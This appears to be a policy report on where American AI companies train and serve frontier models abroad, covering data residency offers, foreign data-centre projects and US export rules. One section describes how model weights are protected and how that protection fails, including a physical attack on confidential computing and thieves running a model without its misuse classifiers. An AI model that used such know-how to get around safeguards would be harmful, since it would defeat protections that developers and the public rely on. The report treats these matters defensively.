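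The announcement was about using existing models. The agreement covers deploying Grok, xAI's family of models, throughout Saudi Arabia, and Humain planned to build Grok into its own software for businesses and government, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Musk called it the first partnership to deploy Grok "across an entire country", as quoted by Oladimeji (2025) in *xAI and Humain to Build 500MW Saudi Arabia Data Center*.

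In the trade publication article *Musk's xAI and HUMAIN partner to build 500MW AI data centre*, Singh calls the site xAI's first large overseas base for training Grok. The companies' statements quoted elsewhere do not support this, and a reporter could easily have assumed that a site this large was for training. Training there is still possible because, as in the UAE, local chat alone would not keep 250,000 chips busy.

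xAI and Humain did not say where the data center would be when they announced the project. Humain has since moved ahead with other construction, seeking bids in May 2026 for infrastructure at a 6-gigawatt campus in east Riyadh, according to MEED. By September it was also seeking outside money, including a $2.5 billion fund for more data centers, Fortune (2026) reported. Humain is looking for investors partly to improve its access to chips. Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, does not yet have the status that makes chips easier to import, and foreign shareholders could help Humain win the US government's trust.

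SpaceXAI has expanded Colossus 2 in Memphis to two and a half times the power planned for the Saudi site. It has little need to do its largest training runs in Saudi Arabia unless it runs out of electricity in the United States.

Amazon agreed with Humain and Nvidia to put 150,000 Nvidia chips, some of them GB300s, in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Fortune (2025). If most are Blackwell chips, they would have the computing power of up to 375,000 H100s and could handle a training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. But Amazon would normally divide a cloud site among many customers, and a customer that wanted all 150,000 chips for three months would have to arrange it well in advance. Amazon's leading AI partner, Anthropic, already has more computing capacity at New Carlisle than the Riyadh chips would provide.

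Google has the larger plan in India. In October 2025 it said it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, a port on the east coast, and described the campus as its largest AI hub outside the United States. The plan includes a landing point for new undersea cables, which would help Google serve customers elsewhere in Asia. Google said the campus would provide AI and cloud services to India and other countries. It did not single out training, but of the four companies in the table it has the most experience training a model across several data centers, so it could add Visakhapatnam to such a training run more easily than most.

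OpenAI was more specific. In February 2026 it agreed to become the first customer of a new data center business belonging to Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company. OpenAI said the capacity would let its most advanced models run in India, with shorter delays and with data kept in the country for government and other sensitive work. It had promised much the same in Britain. The first 100 megawatts would hold about 50,000 Blackwell chips, half as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described expanding to a gigawatt, ten times that capacity, only as a possibility.

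Indian projects can take a long time. Colt took six years from buying the land to operating a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months. Google and Tata have more money and political support than Colt had, but even half that delay would leave their sites well behind the American campuses operating by then.

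### France and Mistral

The French projects differ from the others because the company that wants to train there, Mistral, is French. The larger project is a campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris. In February 2025, France and the UAE announced plans for a gigawatt of AI computing, at a cost of 30 to 50 billion euros. In May 2025, Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, set the planned capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. They said the campus would support every stage of an AI model's life, including training, and aimed to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028.

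Unlike most of the American projects abroad, Fouju has been explicitly described as a place to train models. This is unsurprising, because Mistral has no larger campus at home where it could train instead. If a gigawatt of the total reached computing equipment, Fouju could have about 2 million H100-equivalents, matching the finished Stargate UAE cluster. But Microsoft plans to have more than twice that much computing power at Fairwater Wisconsin in mid-2028, when Fouju may have opened only its first buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

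Mistral's own data center is much smaller but due much sooner. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2025 that Mistral would build a cluster south of Paris to train its models. In March 2026 the company borrowed $830 million to equip the site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. The site was expected to draw 44 megawatts and begin operating by the middle of 2026. A second site, in Sweden, is due in 2027.

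If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the French cluster would have about 34,500 H100-equivalents. It would need almost two years to do the computation that OpenAI's Texas site could do for GPT-6 Astra in 90 days. It is still a big step for Mistral, which said it had trained Mistral Large 3, its leading model of December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Its own cluster would have more than eleven times that capacity, and Mistral could use it for training without depending on an American cloud company, though it would still depend on American chips.

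### Where American labs have trained their models

At least one American company has trained a leading model abroad. Google trained T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, at its data center in Taiwan in 2019, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a 2021 study by Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google. T5 set records on several language tests on release. Its training took about 4 × 10²² operations, according to the study, so GPT-6 Astra's run was roughly 30,000 times larger. Google could train T5 in a small part of an ordinary data center, and the choice of country mattered little.

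The known training locations of larger models are in the United States. Google trained PaLM, its biggest language model of 2022, in Oklahoma, according to its paper on the model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that GPT-4 was trained in Iowa, and OpenAI has named Texas as the training location for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Google is the hardest company to check. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, and the company has data centers in Finland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Singapore and several other countries. But the location of its staff shows very little about where it trains its models. DeepMind researchers trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, at a Google data center in the US state of Georgia in late 2020.

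Google has disclosed less about its Gemini models. The technical report on the first generation does not name the data centers, and the published descriptions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 specify the type of chip but not its location.

Google has so many chips that it could train models on some of them without outsiders noticing. If it holds a quarter of the world's AI computing power, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, it had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Six months later, Epoch AI had located only 1.7 million at Google's American sites. Many of the rest are probably in American buildings that Epoch AI has not surveyed, but some are abroad. Google could be using the chips abroad for rollouts, experiments or even part of a pretraining run. It has the private network to do so and no obvious reason to announce it.

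## Frontier models served from cloud regions abroad

Cloud companies and AI labs publish lists of where customers can run finished models, and these lists show that the weights of leading American models do not all stay in the United States. Amazon offers to process requests to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, entirely within South Korea, India, Australia, Ireland or Sweden. This requires a copy of the weights in each of those countries. For the most capable models, customers outside North America often can't get such a guarantee, or have to wait for it.

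### Three kinds of data residency

Providers use the term "data residency" for very different offers. Suppose a bank in London wants an AI model to summarize a confidential contract.

The weakest offer covers storage only. The provider keeps the contract and the summary on disks in Britain but can process the contract elsewhere. British customers of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, get this offer. As with ChatGPT, OpenAI promises local processing in only three of the ten regions where it will store API data. Britain is not one of the three, and OpenAI's European region covers only the European Economic Area and Switzerland. A chip in Texas could therefore process the bank's contract, and OpenAI would not need to keep the model's weights in Britain.

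Under a second type of offer, the provider promises to process the request somewhere in a wider region. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, a service of its cloud division, AWS. If the bank sends its contract to Bedrock in London and asks for European processing by Opus 5, Amazon may use chips in London, Frankfurt, Stockholm, Milan, Paris, Ireland or Spain, according to AWS's documentation page *Claude Opus 5*. London's inclusion suggests that Amazon has a copy of the weights there, but any given request may go to another country.

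The strictest offer is to process requests only in the customer's own country. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an international organization, headquartered in the United States, that insisted on this. It wanted its engineers to use Anthropic's coding tool with all processing in London, which ruled out Europe-wide routing. AWS set up a route that led only to the models in London and added an access rule that refused requests to any other location. The customer could check the result by searching its activity logs, where every request should appear under London and none under any other location.

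This worked only with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already released three newer versions of Opus by August 2026, when AWS published the account. But the arrangement shows that the weights of two recent Claude models were in London.

The table shows what is available to a London customer, according to the documentation. The entry for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, dates from June 2026 and covers customers who pay per token. There is a separate list for customers who reserve capacity in advance.

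| Service | Models | Where the provider may process the request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, with British storage | All eligible models | No promise to stay in Britain |
| Anthropic's API | Claude 4.6 and later | Anywhere, or only in the United States |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anywhere |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Opus 5 | London or six places in the European Union |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | London only |
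| Microsoft Azure | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini | Britain only |

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises local processing only on the AI chips that run the model. Ordinary processors in other countries may still route the request or extract the text from an uploaded PDF. If a bank in Paris chose European inference for ChatGPT, the model would process its contract in Europe, but the file might still be sent outside Europe.

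OpenAI's project in Britain would have allowed British customers' data to be processed in the country as well as stored there. Since OpenAI paused the project, customers who need its models to run in Britain have had to use other companies' clouds, such as Azure.

### Where the leading models run

Amazon's list of processing locations for Opus 5 is the clearest evidence that model weights go abroad. Amazon guarantees local processing in five countries and may send some customers' requests to seven others: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. It probably has copies of the weights in most of these seven too, although it need not use every place on its list. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.

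Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists regional processing only for customers in the United States and Canada. Customers in London, Tokyo or Mumbai can use the model only if they accept processing anywhere in the world. Amazon does not list the destinations for worldwide routing, so some of the chips running the model may be abroad. Requests from Canada may be processed there, so at least one copy of the model is probably outside the United States.

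A model available in a cloud region may run elsewhere. AWS announced in June 2026 that the earlier Fable 5 was available in Northern Virginia and Stockholm. But AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists guaranteed local processing only in Northern Virginia, and only worldwide routing for Stockholm. The announcement may have meant that customers could send requests to Stockholm, with the chips elsewhere. Microsoft's version of Claude in Sweden similarly has a European address, but inference can happen anywhere, according to InfoQ (2026).

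Customers of Anthropic's own service can choose between worldwide inference, the default, and inference only in the United States, which costs 10 percent more, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Many foreign customers want inference kept outside the United States, but neither option guarantees that. Stored data stays in the United States either way. Some of the default service presumably runs abroad, since Anthropic would have little reason to sell a US-only option if it already ran everything there.

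Customers who want Claude in another region have to use a cloud company. Google Cloud added a Europe-wide option in April 2026. Lyall and Li (2026) describe it as a way to pool chips in several places while keeping data in the chosen geographic area. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, but not Fable, as available for regional use.

OpenAI offers regional processing for newer models in Europe than in the UAE, where the newest is GPT-5.6 Luna. It offers GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra with American or European residency, so copies of both must be in Europe, though OpenAI does not name the country. OpenAI is less clear about GPT-6 Astra, which is on its general data residency list but not among the GPT-6 models it names as supporting European residency at standard speed.

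Microsoft and Amazon also hold copies of OpenAI's models. Microsoft runs them on Azure, and Amazon has sold GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through Bedrock since June 2026, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). The security of OpenAI's weights therefore depends on at least two other companies.

Azure's offers follow the same pattern as Amazon's. Microsoft offers processing worldwide, within a "data zone" such as the European Union, or in a single location. In June, customers paying by the token could use GPT-5.5 in the European data zone, but the newest GPT model they could restrict to Sweden was GPT-5.1, and the newest they could restrict to Norway was GPT-4o, from 2024. Microsoft was therefore already running an OpenAI model in Norway before the Narvik site opened, which makes inference a natural use for its new chips there.

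Google has kept Gemini weights in Britain since at least October 2024, when it began to offer British processing for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model. Google Cloud at first offered customers only worldwide processing for Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model. Neither case shows where Gemini 4 runs now. Google owns its data centers and designs its own AI chips, so it can move weights between countries without involving another company.

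### Why some countries wait

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but Amazon did not offer it in London until June 20, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock in London* (2025). By then Anthropic had already released the model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

The delay was longer in the UAE. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, but in August OpenAI still offered only GPT-5.2 there, a model from December 2025. In Europe, OpenAI at first offered ChatGPT users only local data storage and added local inference in January 2026, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe*.

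Limited computing capacity could explain much of this. AWS recommends routing between regions for most customers because it gives them more capacity and earlier access to new models. London's chips would be busiest during the British working day and could sit partly idle at night, so Amazon needs fewer chips in total if it combines them with chips in other time zones. A company that has just released a very large model and is short of chips has good reason to delay services restricted to one country. It also has to test the model on each set of machines and decide whether enough customers in that country want it.

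Some countries may never get certain models. AWS expects to offer a narrower choice on some of its regional routes for Opus 5 and warns that it might not release new models for them. But new models do not always reach other countries late. Microsoft introduced an Asia-Pacific data zone when it made GPT-5.6 generally available, so customers there could use a new model without sending their data to the United States.

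Security rules can also conflict with data residency. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let Anthropic retain their data for a limited period to look for patterns of misuse. AWS said this data would leave its security boundary. For Fable 5.1, customers must instead agree to review by AWS. A bank that cannot share its contracts might have to avoid both models, even if Amazon offered to run them in London.

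The US government has also limited who can use frontier models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Neither measure required the companies to move the weights, and the order to Anthropic would also have applied to a copy kept in Virginia.

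### How companies protect copies abroad

A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Fable 5.1, for example, comes with classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests for dangerous help with hacking or biology. A thief could run the model without those classifiers.

The simplest way to protect a model's weights is to encrypt them in storage and in transit, so that someone who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read them without the key. But chips can't calculate with encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the server has to decrypt them to run the model. At an ordinary data center, an administrator with enough control over the server could then copy them from memory.

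Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A typical system works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and sends it to a key server, which the weights' owner can keep in the United States.
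4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If both are correct, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected part of the server can read.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside that protected area, which the operating system and the local administrators cannot read.

An administrator in Abu Dhabi or London could turn the server off but could not read the weights. If the host seized the machine and restarted it with different software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the key server would not send the key. The owner could also withhold the key for any other reason, leaving the host with an encrypted file. The same technique can hide a customer's data from the cloud company. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends that the United States promote privacy technology to ease partner countries'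 worries about relying on American computing.

Confidential computing is weakest against attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret signing keys from Intel processors. An attacker with such a key could fake the proof in step 3, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's system for AI chips. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to resist. Confidential computing is a good defense against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but a government that controls the building could have months to work on the hardware.

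Amazon's regional lists show where a model runs but not whether confidential computing protects its weights, so outsiders can't assume every foreign copy has this protection.

Another defense is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. This suits inference because answers are small. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each. Its answers take up 3.2 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would leave plenty of room. At that limit, copying the 1-terabyte model from the earlier example would take more than nine days instead of 80 seconds, even if the thief used the whole connection. The delay gives the owner time to notice, but the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the hardware out of the building.

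Limits like this would be harder to apply at a training site, which has to send out new versions of the weights. A site that produces rollouts would fall in between, because it sends out mostly text but regularly receives new weights for a model that the developer has not released yet.

Companies also restrict their own staff. In *Claude Opus 4.7 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS said that neither its operators nor Anthropic's could ever see customers' prompts and responses. A system that keeps staff away from prompts would probably also make it harder for them to reach the model's weights, but AWS didn't promise that.

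### Who runs the site

The company that runs a model may be different from the one that owns the servers or the building. On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, but Anthropic operates Claude, according to InfoQ. Some European customers find Claude harder to approve because they already trust Microsoft with their data and would have to assess Anthropic as well.

The security of model weights depends more on who physically controls the servers than on which company signed the contract. At a site run by Amazon or Microsoft, the people who can open a server work for an American company, which can screen, monitor and replace them, but they are still subject to local law. Brookings notes that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws may not match American interests. Confidential computing would help because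 local staff would not have the encryption keys and so could not hand them over.

When a local partner runs a site, the people with access answer to a company that may be close to the host government. Epoch AI expects G42 to own the chips at Stargate UAE, which would make it such a site. OpenAI could ask for its own guards, cameras and inspections, but it would depend on G42 to honor the agreement. Brookings argues that the risk depends on who operates a facility, what work it does, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States.

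Besides theft, Brookings lists the dangers of sabotage and covert access that would let an intruder spy on an AI system or manipulate it. Even without obtaining the weights, a host could try to learn what other governments and companies were asking the model.

### What the labs have committed to

The best-known study of this problem is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024). It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to attacking the hardware supply chain, and proposes five levels of security. The first is meant to stop amateurs, and the fifth to stop the most capable states in their highest-priority operations. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely watched systems and using confidential computing.

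Companies have moved away from the first recommendation. Every country that gets local processing needs another copy of the model, and some models now run on several companies' clouds. A small number of systems would be easier to defend, but customers would have to accept processing elsewhere.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels based on RAND's for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. It recommends higher levels for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help with cyberattacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls before the company deploys models that reach "High" capability.

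Anthropic was more specific about which attackers it expected to stop. In May 2025 it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, to Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and most company insiders, but not the few states able to mount sophisticated attacks specifically on Anthropic. Its measures included limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also required itself to document how a model would meet the standard when running on a partner's systems, as is usual abroad.

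In these versions, the companies tied their commitments to a model's capabilities and did not set a separate standard for each country, so Claude Opus 5 should in principle be as well protected in Mumbai as in Virginia. But the same measures may be less effective where the most likely attacker is the host government. Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers, so meeting it would not show that a copy was safe from a capable and determined host government. The companies revise these policies often, and a later version could treat foreign sites differently.

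### Whether a protected copy gives the host the model

One could argue that these copies hardly matter if the host country can't read the weights or run them without the owner's permission, since it has then gained only a service. By this argument, Germany does not acquire Claude's capabilities when Amazon stores the encrypted weights in Frankfurt.

The suspension of Fable 5 supports this view. The government's order covered only foreigners, but on June 12 Anthropic disabled the model for all customers worldwide. Access did not return until July 1, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). If there was a copy in Stockholm, Sweden could not use it during those weeks, because an American company could switch the service off wherever the chips were.

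A host may also be able to gain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Egan describes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, using a fraction of the original computing power. Any customer with enough access to the model could attempt this, even if the weights stayed in Virginia.

The value of a stolen copy also falls with time. Egan cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match the model after 16 months with a quarter of the original computation. The models that companies guarantee to run in a single country are often not their newest, so a thief who targeted Opus 4.6 in London would get an outdated model.

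But the argument depends on the weights staying protected, and a host country can try to break that protection for as long as the hardware is on its soil. A host that stole the weights would also need chips to run them. Many countries have enough for a single copy of a leading model, but a host with 100,000 Blackwell chips could run one for much of its government and economy. A break-in at a large inference site would therefore give the host much more than one at a small cloud site with a few dozen servers, because it would get both the weights and the chips to run them at that scale.

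The host country would probably lose access to future models, replacement chips and American technical support if anyone found out. That risk is a strong deterrent for a country that expects to keep buying from American companies, but it would be much weaker in a war or after a diplomatic break.

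## US rules on where computing capacity and model weights may go

No general US export rule now requires an American company to train its models in the United States or to keep their weights there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have partly imposed both requirements, but the government never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026. American labs were already training their leading models at home before the rule existed, including GPT-4 in Iowa and PaLM in Oklahoma, and they continued after the government dropped it, so training at home is mostly the companies' own choice. The government still controls exports of advanced chips and can attach conditions to individual licenses.

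### Limits on computing capacity abroad

The January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Norway and France, could buy advanced AI chips without restriction. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were effectively barred from buying them. Buyers in most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia, needed licenses for large orders and faced limits on the total.

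A large cloud company from the United States or one of the eighteen allies could avoid applying for each license separately if it met security standards and became a "universal validated end user". Under the regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a company with this status could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

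For an American company with 1 million identical chips, the limits would have worked out as follows.

| Location | Limit | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All other countries combined | At most 50% | At most 500,000 |
| All countries outside the allied group combined | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one country outside the allied group | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

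The company could have put up to 70,000 chips in the UAE. It would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance of 250,000 chips outside the allied group, since three could take only 210,000. But it could have put all 500,000 of its foreign chips in Britain, because allied countries had no individual limits.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the arrangement would let trusted companies expand quickly "while keeping frontier training at home". The requirement to keep half at home was probably easy to meet, because the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. The 7 percent ceiling was much tighter. If Google's planned gigawatt campus in India held 2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the finished Stargate UAE cluster, Google would have needed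 about 29 million worldwide to stay under the ceiling. That is almost six times its estimated total at the end of 2025.

These percentages covered only chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. They would have affected a lab that rented its chips, as OpenAI does, mainly by restricting the companies it rented from. G42, the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, is Emirati and could not have obtained universal status. It could have applied for "national" status, which allowed a company to buy up to the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. If those were H100s, the first stage of Stargate UAE would have fitted within the limit, but the full cluster would have been more than six times the limit.

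The rule also required companies with either status to get permission before training the most advanced closed models, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and the allied group. They could run such models there for customers, and could fine-tune them if that took no more than 25 percent of the computation used in the original training. They would have needed permission to train such a model in Abu Dhabi but not at Narvik.

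The text was unclear about rollouts. A regulator could have counted them as part of training, while a company could have argued that producing them was inference, which the rule allowed.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, which covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took at least 10²⁶ operations. This threshold was ten times the 10²⁵ level associated with models such as GPT-4 (Harithas 2025, Center for Strategic and International Studies). GPT-6 Astra's training took an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, twelve times the threshold. At 30 percent utilization, the full Abilene campus could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days.

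The control had two main exceptions. It did not cover weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, or closed models less powerful than the best of these open models. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

A developer needed a license to send controlled weights to any country unless an exemption applied. The government would normally refuse the license if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and the allied group, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The control also covered weights produced in foreign data centers that used controlled American chips, so training abroad on those chips would not have avoided it, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

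American companies could move weights to their own sites abroad much more easily. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* let companies from the United States and the allied group receive weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if the facility met the security requirements. OpenAI could therefore have sent a model to a qualifying site it operated in Abu Dhabi, but it would have needed a license to give the weights to G42, and the government would probably have refused.

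The security requirements obliged the company to store the weights on devices that no other organization used, vet staff with unescorted access to the data center, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. For the 1-terabyte model in the earlier examples, this would have applied to any connection faster than about half a megabit per second. Almost any useful inference service would have needed a faster connection than that, so the rule allowed inference abroad but required tight control over how users reached the model.

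### How the rule ended

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before many of the rule's requirements were due to apply. The department told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). On May 15, the American and Emirati governments announced the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

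The change made much larger foreign sites possible. Egan describes a deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Under the Diffusion Rule, all the buyers in a country who lacked one of the special statuses could have imported a combined total of about 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if the country's government had signed an agreement with the United States.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. The weights exemption was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself legally a rule.

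The uncertainty lasted until November 19, 2026, when the replacement took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and stated that the government had never enforced it. The repeal removed the limits on the share of computing capacity abroad. It also deleted the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, so the restriction on training models in that category abroad no longer applies to anything.

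The government kept the part of the old system that applies US export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. It could therefore impose new limits on where the chips can go without first having to establish legal authority over them.

### What the law restricts now

The November rule mainly concerns who uses a data center. Until then, US export law had largely not restricted remote use. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore train on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

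The new license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, which regulators calculate as:

Performance = peak trillion operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, compared with about 40,000 for a Blackwell chip. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips, far too few to pretrain a frontier model. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips across connected sites.

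The 2,304 chips that ByteDance rented from Nscale in Norway would be more than seven times the threshold. If the arrangement continues, Nscale may need a license by mid-February 2027 to keep providing them. But the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which ByteDance runs at large scale. Here current law does depend on the workload, though it concerns Chinese customers and does not limit where American companies train.

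The rule requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts American companies if the exporter files reports. As far as the rule's published summary shows, an American company can use its chips in those countries for training or inference without losing the exemption.

Several other measures resemble a domestic quota or a limit on training but do something else:

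- In January 2026 the government set terms for selling certain chips to China. Under these terms, published in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau can be no more than half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. This limits chip sales to China, not American companies' data centers abroad.
- On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department also issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Its concern was the training of Chinese models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).
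- President Trump's order of July 2025 on AI exports created a program to promote packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. The order requires participants to follow export controls, but it does not set a domestic share of computing or reserve training for American sites.
- The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a defense bill, would have given American buyers priority over buyers in countries such as China when chips were scarce. Congress left it out of the final defense act.

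Individual licenses are harder to assess because US law generally keeps license applications confidential. The government can attach conditions to a license for a particular site. It could bar a Gulf data center from training frontier models, or require extra protection for weights there, without the public finding out. OpenAI may therefore not be free to train its next model at Stargate UAE, even though no general rule forbids it.

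### The argument over location limits

Supporters of limits note that chips are easier to control than ideas. Egan, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that algorithms and expertise spread easily, while chips are physical goods with a narrow supply chain. She recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners less powerful computing. In her view, countries with plentiful energy, capital and fast permits could otherwise build data centers that surpass America's. She singles out nondemocratic countries, and wants safeguards on the Gulf projects so that the UAE and Saudi Arabia cannot overtake the United States in AI computing.

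Egan proposes making Britain and Australia trusted partners in frontier AI, partly because American companies have trouble getting enough electricity at home. She does not want all frontier training to stay in the United States, and a strict rule requiring that would rule out the two countries' help.

She also accepts much of the case against broad restrictions, which can alienate allies and encourage them to look for other suppliers. She notes that even close allies have called for AI computing that does not depend on the United States. China is spending heavily to provide an alternative, including almost $100 billion through a state fund for its chip industry.

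Critics of the Diffusion Rule said its fixed limits fit the market poorly. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that some of the ratios and caps "defy market logic" and could quickly become outdated. It also points out that the rule split the European Union's internal market. Only ten of the 27 member states were in the allied group, so an American cloud company with universal status could have put up to half its chips in Spain but only 7 percent in neighboring Portugal.

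Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it was announced, according to Nextgov. As the main seller of the chips, it had a commercial interest in fewer limits, but the ceilings could also have slowed cloud companies that wanted to build abroad. In the earlier example, a company that had placed 70,000 of its million chips in the UAE would have had to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each additional chip there. If it could not get enough electricity for those chips in the United States or an allied country, it might have had to turn the Emirati customer away.

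It is less certain that the customer would then have bought from China. Rhodium Group wrote that China could make advanced chips in growing numbers with older equipment, and cited a Financial Times report that the share of usable chips on one production line had risen from 20 to 40 percent. But Chinese manufacturers would have had to meet heavy demand at home before supplying large sites abroad. Chinese labs also preferred to train on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which suggests that a country seeking a frontier-scale cluster in 2025 would have struggled to find a Chinese equivalent. Chinese chips were a more realistic alternative for inference, which many of them already handled in China.

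The Trump administration tried to discourage that alternative too. According to Nextgov, when it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it again presented wider use of American technology as a goal.

Events since May 2025 partly support both sides. American labs have kept their known frontier training in the United States without a legal requirement, which weakens the case for a domestic quota. But companies have planned sites in the Gulf and India far larger than the old ceilings would easily have allowed. If those sites reach full size, keeping frontier training out of them will depend on the companies' decisions and any conditions in their government licenses.

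## Why companies place training and inference where they do

Some data centers that American companies have planned abroad are large enough to train a frontier model, but no American company is publicly known to use one that way. The table compares the main foreign sites with two American campuses. The last column gives the largest training run each site could complete in 90 days at 30 percent utilization. Where no published estimate exists, each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

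| Site | Chip owner | Tenant | Stated workload | Status in December 2026 | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run (10²⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
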